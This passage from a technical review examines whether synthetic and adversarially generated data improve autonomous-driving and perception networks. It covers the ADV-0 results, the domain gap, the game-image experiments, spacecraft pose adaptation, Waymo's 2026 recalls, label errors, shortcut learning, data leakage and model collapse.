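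The ADV-0 experiments support the same conclusion. Averaged over six learning algorithms, training against ADV-0 rather than on recorded traffic cut crashes in ordinary traffic from 20.9% to 15.9% and raised route completion from 69.2% to 74.2%. More aggressive training did not work as well. A simple heuristic attacker caused collisions with one trained network in 70% of test scenes, compared with 41% for ADV-0. But networks trained against this attacker crashed in 20.1% of ordinary scenes and completed 68.2% of their routes, about the same as networks trained on recorded traffic. They even crashed more often against the heuristic attacker itself (27.9%) than networks trained with ADV-0 did (21.7%). In a separate test, always choosing the worst case also gave poorer results than choosing among several difficult ones.

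*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also tested the networks on rare, dangerous situations from real recordings, replayed in the simulator. When the other vehicles could react, training with ADV-0 reduced near misses from 90% to 63% and made the driving smoother. The researchers reported that applying ADV-0 to two existing motion planners improved safety but reduced efficiency.

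The study also includes a mathematical lower limit on performance in real traffic, but it is of little use because it guarantees nothing unless the generated traffic is almost identical to that of the original traffic model. The limit subtracts a penalty that grows with the divergence between the two. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, which makes each later step count 1% less, the penalty is 140 times the highest possible score multiplied by the square root of the divergence.

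Training on failures therefore seems to help in simulation if the failures are varied and not too extreme. However, the two studies share researchers, a simulator and a source of recordings, so they do not confirm each other independently. The networks also drove very badly. Even the best crashed in more than a tenth of nine-second scenes, while Feng and colleagues put the average US driver at about two crashes per million miles. Almost any practice at avoiding collisions may help a network that bad, so the results may not hold for one that is nearly roadworthy. *ScenePilot* also tests several versions of its retrained network and reports the best, so part of the improvement may be luck unless that version was chosen using separate scenes.

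### Removing implausible and unavoidable crashes

Developers can remove implausible crashes by limiting how hard vehicles accelerate and turn, or by penalising paths that are unlikely in recorded traffic. These methods do not remove crashes that the car cannot avoid, because another driver's movement can be plausible and still cause one.

Mei and colleagues count a scene as solvable if at least one way of driving gets through it safely. Nobody can try every way of driving, so they used a rule-based expert driver and trained the generator to favour attacks that this driver survived. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The scenes remained dangerous, as the vehicles came within about 0.58 seconds of a collision on average.

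The expert can be wrong in two ways. It can survive scenes that a car with ordinary sensors could not, because it knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. It may also fail in scenes where swerving would have worked, because it responds to threats only by braking or accelerating.

Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on when the scene begins. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h the car needs about 7 metres to stop, so it stops in time. At 50 km/h it needs about 16 metres, so the crash is unavoidable if the scene begins with the child's first step. If the scene begins a few seconds earlier, the network can learn to slow down beside parked vans. It would lose that chance if developers discarded the scene as unavoidable.

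Developers should apply these filters only to training data and to searches for faults they can fix. Real traffic includes some crashes that the car could not have avoided, so a test that leaves them out will underestimate the crash rate.

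## Does training on synthetic data improve performance in the real world?

Many of the improvements described so far were measured in a simulator. Bernhard tested his retrained pedestrian detector in one, and Mei and colleagues did the same with their driving networks. A network trained on images from a simulator usually does worse on images from a real car's camera than on images from that simulator. Engineers use the term "domain gap" for both this loss of performance and the difference between the images that causes it.

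### Appearance, content and labels

Synthetic images differ from real ones partly in appearance, including texture, light, lens effects and sensor noise. A simulated road may be too clean, or its shadows too sharp. Developers can reduce these differences with better rendering and a model of their own camera, or use domain randomisation to make the network less sensitive to them. If they have unlabelled real images, they can also train on those, a method called domain adaptation.

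Content means which objects occur, where and how often. If a simulated city has no wheelchair users, a better renderer will not add them. Wrenninge and Unger's results hint at a content gap, because the network's score fell far more for buses than for people, although the same renderer drew both. The simulated buses may simply have looked unlike those in the network's training photographs. Games can have the same problem because, as *A survey of synthetic data augmentation methods in computer vision* (2024) points out, their environments are general and not tailored to the task. To close a content gap, developers have to change the scenes, for example by adding new bus models or by matching the frequency of each object to real records.

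Labels can differ even when the images match. *How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap* (2024) needed bounding boxes to train a detector on existing pictures of a satellite, which came with only its position and orientation. The paper describes making a rough wireframe model of the satellite by looking at the pictures, then using the known positions to work out where the box should go in each one. It calls the model faulty. If the model left out the tip of an antenna, for instance, many of the boxes would be slightly too small, and a detector would learn to draw them that way. Better rendering or more images would not fix this, so developers have to correct the labelling rule and apply it again.

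Developers can estimate how much of the performance gap comes from appearance and how much from content by rebuilding recorded scenes in the simulator, with the same objects in the same places and the same labelling rule. Suppose a network trained on real images scores 80 on the recordings, 70 on the rebuilt copies and 55 on the simulator's usual scenes. Appearance then accounts for about 10 points, and content for the other 15, including any difference in difficulty. This measures the loss when a network trained on real images is tested on synthetic ones, and the loss in the other direction may be larger or smaller.

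### A fair comparison

Developers can find out whether synthetic data help by training one network on real data, another on synthetic data and a third on both, then testing all three on real images not used in training. Comparing the first two networks shows whether synthetic data can replace real data, and comparing the third with the first shows whether adding synthetic data to real data improves performance.

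A network trained on both real and synthetic images has an unfair advantage if it receives more data than the network it is compared with. Synthetic images cost money that developers could have spent on labelling more real ones, so the fairest comparison is with a network trained only on real images, with the same total budget. Developers should train all the networks for long enough to reach their best performance, and repeat the training several times because results vary by chance.

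Published experiments rarely meet all these conditions. Some do report enough about their costs for a rough calculation.

### Street scenes from a video game

Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, took 24,966 images from *Grand Theft Auto V*. They could not see the game's code, so they intercepted the instructions it sent to the graphics card and used them to identify which patches of an image had the same shape and surface texture. Once a person had labelled a patch as, say, pavement, the software gave the same label to matching patches in every other image. Labelling took 49 hours, or 7 seconds per image, compared with an hour per image for CamVid, a set of real street scenes.

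The researchers trained a network to assign every pixel to one of 11 classes and tested it on 233 real CamVid images. The scores below are the average overlap between predicted and true areas, with each class weighted equally. The labelling times are calculated from the reported time per image.

| Training data | Labelling time | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All 367 real images | 367 hours | 65.0% |
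| Game images only | 49 hours | 43.6% |
| A quarter of the real images, plus game images | 141 hours | 63.9% |
| A third of the real images, plus game images | 171 hours | 65.2% |
| Half of the real images, plus game images | 233 hours | 66.5% |
| All the real images, plus game images | 416 hours | 68.9% |

The game images could not replace real ones, since the network trained only on them scored 21 points lower than the one trained on all the real images. But a network trained on the game images and a third of the real ones matched that score, and labelling its training data took less than half the time.

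Labelling 49 more real images would have taken about as long as the 49 hours spent on the game images, but would probably have raised the score by less. Among networks trained on both kinds of image, the largest gain per added real image was 1.3 points for about 31 images. At that rate, 49 images would add about 2 points, compared with the 3.9 that the game images added. This estimate leaves out the work of writing the labelling software. It also uses a rate from networks that already had the game images, and a network without them might gain more from each real image. CamVid's images are also video frames, so a third of them may still show most of the same streets, and training on that third may not have made real data as scarce as it seems.

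On a second dataset, KITTI, Richter and colleagues had only 100 real images for training and 46 for testing. Adding the game images raised the mean overlap from 59.0% to 61.6%. The gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0% to 29.7%, while the average of the other ten classes fell by about 0.1 points. Scores dropped for cyclists (from 27.9% to 22.6%), signs (from 43.2% to 40.5%) and fences (from 46.0% to 42.8%).

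With 46 test images, the smaller changes could be chance, but the change for pedestrians is much too large to dismiss so easily. A developer of a safety-critical system would care about it far more than about the average, and before using the network would want to know why the results for cyclists got worse.

### When synthetic data beat real data

In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) trained a car detector only on images from the same game. It outperformed a detector trained on 2,975 real images from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, when both were tested on 7,481 real photographs from KITTI, also taken in Germany. The scores are average precision, and a detection counted as correct if its box had an overlap of at least 0.7 with the true one.

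| Training images | Easy cars | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the game | 55.4% | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| 50,000 from the game | 68.6% | 50.1% | 39.3% |
| 200,000 from the game | 68.0% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| 2,975 real (Cityscapes) | 62.5% | 42.7% | 35.7% |

Networks trained on game images outperformed those trained on real images only when they had far more images to learn from. With 10,000 game images, they did worse at every level of difficulty, and Johnson-Roberson and colleagues conclude that a single game image has less variety and training value than a real one. Some of the game images also show the same scene, because the software could save up to five versions of it in different weather. But the game images didn't need labelling by hand, so using more of them took only extra computing time.

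The labels may have put the real images at a disadvantage. Cityscapes labels cars as areas of pixels, and the researchers drew each box around a coarse version of these areas. If a car fills 40 by 25 pixels and the coarse outline is 3 pixels too small on every side, the resulting box has an overlap of only 0.65 with the correct one. A detector that learned to draw such boxes would fail the test even when it found the car. The game boxes were much tighter, because the software refined them using the distance of each pixel. Some of the advantage of the game images could therefore come from their labels, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

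Both detectors, including the "simulation only" one, started with weights from a network trained on ImageNet's photographs. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to detect cars from game images once it has learned a good deal from real photographs.

The two game experiments, which seem to conflict on whether synthetic data can replace real data, used different tasks and compared the game with different real data. Richter and colleagues took their real training and test images from the same dataset, and the game images did much worse than the real ones. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues trained on one real dataset and tested on another, with a different camera and different streets, so the real training images also had a domain gap. Synthetic data may well be a better choice than a small real dataset from elsewhere, such as the German signs in Hawkins's example, but a worse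 one than recordings from the car's own camera on the roads where it will drive.

Shafaei, Little and Schmidt (2016), in *Play and Learn*, also trained a network on game images. With more than 60,000 of them, its error on real images was similar to that of a network trained on real data. This is hard to reconcile with the 21-point difference on CamVid. The choice of measure may explain some of the discrepancy, because Richter and colleagues gave a small class such as poles as much weight as the road.

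Adding synthetic data does not always help. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues describe an earlier project with 13,000 synthetic street images in which training on a mix of real and synthetic data worked only as well as training on real data. In Laux and colleagues' preliminary test, extra training on simulated aerial images made a person detector worse.

### How to mix real and synthetic data

Developers who train on both kinds of data at once have to decide how much each should count:

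total loss = λ × average loss on real images + (1 − λ) × average loss on synthetic images

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. If Richter and colleagues had drawn images at random from all their data, only one in 69 would have been real, and most groups of eight would have contained no real images. They instead put four real and four synthetic images in every group, so λ was ½. Over 50,000 groups, the network saw each real image about 545 times and each synthetic image 8 times.

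A low λ lets the simulator's errors dominate. A high one makes the network see the few real images so often that it may memorise them. The best value depends on how much real data there is, as a simple example shows. Suppose developers want to know the average height of adults. They can measure n real people, whose heights have a standard deviation σ of 10 cm, or use a simulator whose people are too tall by b = 1 cm on average. If they give the simulator's answer a weight of w, then

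expected squared error = (1 − w)² × σ²/n + w² × b²

best w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²)

A mixture that helps early in a project can do harm later, when there are more real measurements. With 100 real people, the best weight for the simulator is one half, which halves the expected squared error compared with using the real measurements alone. With 10,000, the best weight is about 1%, and the simulator reduces the error by only 1%. If the developers kept the weight at one half, the error would be 25 times as large as without the simulator.

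Neural networks can avoid some of this harm by learning to treat synthetic images differently from real ones. Even so, gains from synthetic data should usually shrink as the amount of real data grows. The game experiments used between 100 and 2,975 real images, so they give little reason to expect the same gains for a company with millions of them.

However, the amount of real data varies between conditions. A developer with a million labelled images may have only ten of wheelchair users after dark. Synthetic data could still be useful there even if they no longer improved the overall score. The KITTI result for pedestrians seems to be an example, since the network had learned almost nothing about them from the real images. Developers should therefore measure the benefit separately for each condition, and reduce the share of synthetic data only where real images are plentiful.

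Instead of mixing synthetic and real data, developers can pre-train the network on synthetic data alone and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on real data. Pre-training teaches the network general shapes, and fine-tuning adjusts it to the real camera and labelling rule. Richter and colleagues combined the two approaches by training on mixed data first and then finishing with 4,000 rounds on real images only.

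Fine-tuning on real data can also erase what the network learned from synthetic data. If only the synthetic data include wheelchair users after dark, fine-tuning no longer trains the network to recognise them. Developers can include some synthetic examples of rare conditions in fine-tuning, and should test the network on those conditions again afterwards, with real images if they have any.

### Adapting to unlabelled real images

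Spacecraft provide a cleaner test of the appearance gap than streets do. A vehicle that repairs satellites or removes debris has to work out another spacecraft's pose (its position and orientation) from camera images. Collecting labelled images for this in space is impractical, according to *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024), so developers train on synthetic ones.

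*SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset from Stanford University and the European Space Agency (ESA) for measuring the gap. It has 59,960 computer-generated images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a half-scale model. The lighting in some photographs imitates sunlight reflected by the Earth ("lightbox"), and in the others it imitates direct sunlight ("sunlamp"). Every image shows the same kind of satellite, so differences in content are small and most of the gap should come from appearance.

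The gap between synthetic and real images had also persisted in an earlier competition. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) reports that the organisers gave the synthetic images the same camera properties as the real ones. *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) notes that the deep-learning entries still overfitted to the synthetic images and had limited accuracy on real ones.

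For the second competition, in 2021, entrants received the laboratory images without labels. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) reports that the best average rotation errors were 2.73° in direct sunlight and 3.19° in the lightbox. An error of 3.19° would misplace a handle one metre from the satellite's centre by less than 6 cm. But the average would also be 3.19° if 99 estimates in 100 were off by 1.4° and one was off by 180°.

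The top entrants all used some laboratory images in training, so these results do not measure how well a network does after training on synthetic data alone. ESA acknowledged in the competition's instructions that a mission's developers would not normally have such images before launch, so a team preparing for launch should expect larger errors. The scores measure how far domain adaptation can close the gap once images from the operating environment exist. The laboratory also only imitates space, so there may be a further gap between its photographs and images from orbit.

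One way to adapt a network is self-training, which *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) applied to this dataset. In outline, developers

1. train a network on labelled synthetic images,
2. run it on the unlabelled real images,
3. keep the predictions that seem reliable and treat them as labels, called pseudo-labels, and
4. train the network on these images too, then repeat.

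The method's success depends on the third step. Suppose the first network is right on 700 of 1,000 real images, and the filter keeps 400, of which 380 are right. The pseudo-labels are then 95% correct, but they come mostly from images the network could already handle, and the 20 wrong labels train it to repeat its mistakes. Developers can use geometry to catch some of these errors, by rejecting a prediction if no possible pose would put the satellite's corners where the network marked them.

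Other methods train the network until its internal features look alike for synthetic and real images. This causes errors if the two sets of images differ in content. For example, half of the synthetic street images might contain a pedestrian, while only a tenth of the real ones do. If the features match perfectly, a network that is always right on synthetic images will report pedestrians in half of the real images, so it will be wrong on at least 40% of the real images. Developers should match the content of the synthetic images to that of the real ones before they adapt the appearance.

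*Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) describes a third approach, which works within the limits of a real mission. The developers train the network on synthetic images only, then refine it with real images when these become available. The drawback is that the refined network differs from the one they tested on the ground.

Carmakers are in a better position because their fleets constantly record unlabelled images, which makes adaptation practical for ordinary conditions. Adaptation helps much less with situations the fleets have hardly ever recorded, and those are the situations for which developers most want synthetic data.

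### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo uses simulation to train and test its cars, but its recalls in 2026 show that this did not prevent some serious failures on the road.

The first recall, over the flooding defect, covered 3,791 vehicles. According to the company's report to NHTSA, the car that drove into the water in April had already detected it, so a shortage of flood images in the training data is not an obvious explanation. The fault may lie in how the software estimated the water's depth or chose what to do.

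Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather and changed their maps to keep them off roads at risk of flooding. It was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver, after cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that its new software recognised these zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Because the update changed both recognition and decision-making, even a successful fix would not have shown which was at fault. All the affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

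The failures recurred when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo then tightened its operating limits, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo said that none of these entries had caused a collision or an injury, and it had not yet finished a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

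A second recall on the same day had a clearer cause. In May a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight, Tiền Phong reported. More pictures of police officers would not have fixed this, because the car had recognised the signal. A simulator could easily have produced the sequence if someone had included a scenario in which traffic hides the officer.

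None of the recalls shows that training data, synthetic or real, caused the failures. Nor do they show that simulation was useless, since nobody knows how often the cars would have failed without it. Evidence in Waymo's favour has the same problem. Based on more than 170 million miles of driving, the company calculates that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes with pedestrians, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Even if that figure is right, it does not measure how much synthetic data contributed.

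Readers could estimate a failure rate only if Waymo published how many closed lanes its cars encountered as well as how many they entered. Eleven entries would be a rate of 1% if the cars had encountered 1,100 closures and 0.01% if they had encountered 110,000. To measure the effect of synthetic data, Waymo would also have to train versions of the software with and without it, then compare them on the same recorded closures.

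## What faults can selection and generation introduce?

Selecting and generating training data can accidentally introduce several kinds of fault, some of which raise the test score while making the network worse. Comparing networks trained with and without synthetic data can therefore mislead if the data contain faults. Deliberate tampering can exploit some of the same weaknesses but needs different defences.

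### Learning the generator instead of the object

Training favours any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns unrelated to the object, which engineers call shortcuts. For example, if developers add synthetic images mainly to one class, the network can label images correctly by detecting whether they are synthetic.

In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish two-chamber from four-chamber views in heart ultrasound scans, using 400 images of each. In the most extreme case, every two-chamber image was real and every four-chamber image came from a diffusion model. The network did well on new images with the same pairing, but its accuracy on real four-chamber images and synthetic two-chamber images was close to zero. A test set with the same pairing as the training data would not have revealed this failure.

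Raja Babu and colleagues also tried less extreme mixtures. If a share α of the two-chamber images is real and the same share of the four-chamber images is synthetic, a network that only distinguishes real images from synthetic ones classifies a share α of the training images correctly. That is 90% at α = 0.9, but no better than guessing at α = 0.5. Accuracy was steady when α was around 0.5, so the researchers recommend a balanced mix.

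Balance is hard to achieve for rare conditions. Suppose developers have no real images of wheelchair users after dark and generate 5,000. They can also generate 5,000 night scenes without wheelchair users, so that the network doesn't learn to associate synthetic night images with wheelchair users. But the real night images all lack wheelchair users, so the network can still learn to associate real images with their absence, and every image it sees in service is real. Only real images of wheelchair users after dark can break that association, so even a few are valuable.

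Pasted objects create a similar shortcut, because a detector can learn to find the faint edges that pasting leaves. *Cut, Paste and Learn* compared ways of blending kitchen objects into a background and tested the resulting detectors on real images.

| Blending method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also changes the lighting | 58.4 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
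| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with different methods | 73.7 |

Repeating a scene with the same object but different edges works because the edges stop helping the detector find the object. Adding pasted objects that the detector had to ignore raised the score to 76.2, possibly because a pasted edge then no longer indicated a target.

Developers cannot rely on seeing such flaws. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (2023) reports that images from generative adversarial networks contain artefacts that people may not notice, and that many of these appear in most or all images from a given generator. Developers can train a second network to distinguish real images from synthetic ones. If it succeeds, a shortcut is available, although the main network may not use it. Failure does not rule out a shortcut, because a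 network of another design might pick up different artefacts. Developers can test directly whether the main network uses the shortcut by reversing the pairing, as Raja Babu and colleagues did.

Artefacts can also reduce accuracy when every training image has them. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), researchers added noise to real photographs and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to remove it, which kept the content but introduced the generator's artefacts. A network trained on the altered photographs did worse than one trained on the originals, however slight the alteration. Even photographs that had been altered fairly strongly were better training data than fully synthetic images, so differences in content also reduced accuracy.

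Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use the fact that the software making a synthetic image can record which pixels belong to the object. They add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = sum, over pixels outside the object, of (change in the object's score per unit change in the pixel)²

The penalty discourages the network from relying on the background. The researchers report good results in locating objects, recognising actions in video and classifying images. However, the penalty does not cover artefacts within the object, and it could suppress useful context, such as the road beneath a small, blurred car.

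### Wrong labels in real data

People who label real images miss many objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled the KITTI street scenes. Several people marked the visible objects, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people classified each object. The new labels cover 63,348 objects, compared with 39,597 in the original labels. Experts checked a random sample of images and found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. The 41.5% includes objects in areas that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled and marked "don't care". On Cityscapes, the original labels missed 11.1%.

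The table shows the errors in KITTI as percentages of the original number of labels. The last column counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed.

| Error | All objects | Larger, clearer objects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| Badly placed box | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% |

Most of the missing objects are therefore small or hard to identify, but they can still matter for safety. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 42 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 57 metres to stop, so it could not stop before reaching an adult at that distance.

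A smaller check gave similar results. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) relabelled 97 KITTI images that originally had 566 boxes. It added 430 boxes, all but five of them around cars, and removed 41. Real datasets can also contain labels for objects that nobody can see, as simulated ones do. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to look for errors, gives examples of KITTI boxes around objects that are almost completely hidden.

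Leaving a pedestrian unlabelled in the training data trains the network to treat similar people as background, and the same omission in the test data can hide a failure. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are unlabelled because they are small or in shadow. If the network misses all of those and 45 of the other 900, its measured miss rate is 5% but its true miss rate is 14.5%. Penquitt and colleagues found that the choice of labels greatly affected detectors' scores but changed their ranking little. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between networks, but not for supporting a claim about how often a network misses people.

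Software can help find label errors by flagging places where a detector disagrees with the labels, for people to check. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tried this on pedestrians in the KITTI dataset, at least 18% of whom had missing or inaccurate labels. Even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

Careless checking can introduce more label errors than it removes. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a reviewer who checks them all makes the wrong decision one time in ten, the reviewer corrects 45 labels but spoils 95 good ones, which leaves 100 errors. A majority vote of 11 such reviewers would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but many of them are likely to misjudge the same dark, blurred figure.

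### Generated images that do not match their labels

A generative model can fail to produce the requested object. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used diffusion models to add unusual objects to street photographs for testing detectors. Sometimes the model added no object, changed only the background or removed an object from the original. They discarded these images by hand. For one dataset they made 3,580 images and tested detectors on 3,539, which suggests that they rejected about 1%. They replaced only objects that covered at least 3,000 pixels, so that people could judge the results. A pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 15 wide covers at most 600 pixels and would be much harder to check.

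The wording of a request can also cause errors. "Pedestrian crossing" may mean stripes on a road or a person walking across it. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) found that ImageNet's "whiskey jug" class contains only clay jars with distinctive labels, while Stable Diffusion's images reflected a broader meaning of the term. The researchers generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, ran a classifier on them to find mismatches and changed the requests for 105 classes. Developers can do the same with a small batch before generating a whole dataset.

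### Bias that the generator inherits or amplifies

A set of images may misrepresent the world even when every image matches its label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes image generators that associate poverty only with dark skin, even when prompted for something else. A model that generates driving scenes could similarly learn to place nearly all wheelchair users on pavements in daylight.

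Guidance, which makes a diffusion model follow requests more closely, can amplify such a bias. In an idealised version with strength g,

probability of a picture is proportional to P(picture) × P(caption | picture)^g

Suppose 90% of the training pictures captioned "wheelchair user" show a manual chair and 10% a powered one, and people were three times as likely to write that caption for a manual chair as for a powered one. Without extra guidance (g = 1), 10% of the generated pictures show a powered chair. With g = 3, the odds against a powered chair rise from 9:1 to 81:1, so only 1.2% show one.

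Generated images may also be less varied than real ones. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, classifiers trained on real photographs did better on synthetic images than classifiers trained on synthetic images did on real photographs. The researchers suggest this may be because the synthetic images lacked variety. Keeping only the most typical images could reduce variety further without improving the network. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) concludes that generated scans with typical features are not necessarily the most useful for training a classifier.

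Developers can reduce inherited bias by requesting each important variant separately, for example 500 manual chairs and 500 powered ones, and counting how many of each they receive. None of these studies measured how this bias affects a pedestrian detector. Developers could measure the effect by comparing the detector's miss rates for the two types of chair in real images.

### Data leakage

Test scores are often inflated because the frames of a video were split at random, which leaks information between the training and test data. With 80% of the frames used for training and 20% for testing, about 96% of the test frames have at least one neighbour in the training set, and at ten frames per second neighbouring frames look almost identical. Altered copies cause the same problem. If one version of a street scene is in the training data and a snowy version is in the test data, the network may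 score well because it has memorised the street.

Keeping each drive in one set doesn't solve this if cars return to the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) studied online mapping, in which a network uses the car's sensors to draw nearby lane dividers, road edges and crossings without a stored map. The researchers divided by area two standard datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and retrained existing networks. The scores below are the mean average precision of one network, MapTRv2.

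| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| The same, after separating areas | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Score, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score, separate areas of the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Score, mostly separate cities | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Some of the drop could come from harder streets in the new test sets, although the researchers tried to balance area types, road features, weather and time of day. But a second experiment is difficult to explain without memorisation. Using four times as many frames from the nuScenes drives raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points on separate areas. A team that trusted the original split might have spent its budget on more frames of the same streets.

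For a robotaxi that always drives on the same streets, a test on those streets is relevant, but it is weak evidence of how well the network would map a new district. To measure that, developers should separate the training and test areas before they augment or generate any data, and leave a gap between them. They should also keep the test recordings out of the generator's training data, because the generator could reproduce parts of them in new training images.

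### When training and test images share a generator

Information can also leak between the training and test sets through the software that makes the images. If one fog model produces both sets, a good test result shows only that the network has learned to handle that fog model. Neither set would contain effects the model leaves out, such as halos around headlights.

In the stop-sign use case, the development and verification data could share a fog model. Hawkins describes mathematical fog models for augmenting the development data and artificial haze for the verification images, but does not say whether the two use the same software. A separate team creates the verification data, but both teams could still use the same software library.

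To rule it out, the developers would need a record of the software, version and settings used for every altered image. They could then test the network with a second fog model that makes different assumptions, since another program based on the same formula would have the same omissions. Training a second generator separately may not be enough, because *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* found related artefacts in independently trained adversarial networks.

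Tests in real fog would provide the best evidence. If the detector found 59 out of 59 independently chosen signs in real fog, the developers could be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of such signs. Fifty-nine frames of one sign would not be enough, because they are not independent.

### Model collapse

A generator can lose rare cases, especially if developers train it on the output of an earlier one. An event that makes up 1% of reality is absent from a random sample of 100 with a probability of

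0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Developers cannot rely on a generator fitted only to that sample to restore the event. Suppose they draw a new sample of 100 examples from the generator, fit another generator to it and repeat. Even if every generator copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, the probability that the event has disappeared rises to 53% by the second sample and 73% by the fifth, because an event missing from one sample cannot appear in later ones.

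In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this degradation "model collapse". In the early stage, models lose information about rare cases. Later they confuse concepts and lose most of their variety. After nine generations of training on its own output, a language model answered a prompt about church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) warn that the early stage is easy to overlook, because overall performance may seem to improve while performance on minority data falls.

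Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally add new data to what they already have. They found that models do not collapse if generated data accumulate alongside the real data. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n samples with variance σ², then generates n more samples around that estimate. The expected squared error after k generations is

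replacing the data each time: (σ²/n) × k

keeping all the data: (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The first error grows without limit, but the second never exceeds 1.65 times its starting value, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. This protects what the real data contain, but in the example of the 1% event, it does not help in the 37% of cases where the original sample missed the event.

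In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) studied image generators and concluded that quality or variety declines unless each generation of models receives enough fresh real data.

Perception networks are less exposed to this than generators because they produce labels, not images. Training a pedestrian detector once on generated pictures does not create the loop, although those pictures still lack any rare cases that the generator lost. The loop arises if developers retrain a generator on its own images, or pre-train a world model on internet videos that include generated ones. A fleet that records real streets every day makes complete collapse unlikely, but rare conditions are at greater risk of being lost because the fleet seldom records them. Developers should therefore mark generated data, keep all real examples of rare conditions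 in the generator's training set, and count those conditions in the output of each new version.

### When one model selects, labels and grades the data

Real recordings offer less protection against faults if developers use models to select and label them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe pipelines in which vision-language models select recordings, other networks label them and software checks the labels. They recommend that experts still verify complicated scenes.

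Suppose a car's network confidently mistakes wheelchair users after dark for street furniture. Software that selects images the network is uncertain about will skip these recordings. If one is selected for another reason, a labelling network trained on similar data may not draw a box around the person. The automatic check then accepts the label because it matches the prediction. If the same process labels the test data, the miss counts as a correct answer. Each round of retraining also adds more images in which a wheelchair user is labelled as background.

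Adding automatic stages helps only if they make different mistakes. If three stages each miss 10% of wheelchair users independently, all three miss 1 in 1,000, but if they share a weakness, all three may miss the same 1 in 10.

Human reviewers are not fully independent either, because they may accept a model's suggestion when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues measured this bias in 2026 by comparing people's answers with and without a suggested class. It was clear for some everyday objects but weak or absent for KITTI's street scenes. People may therefore judge suggested boxes in street scenes fairly well, but they will not find a person the model missed if they check only those boxes.

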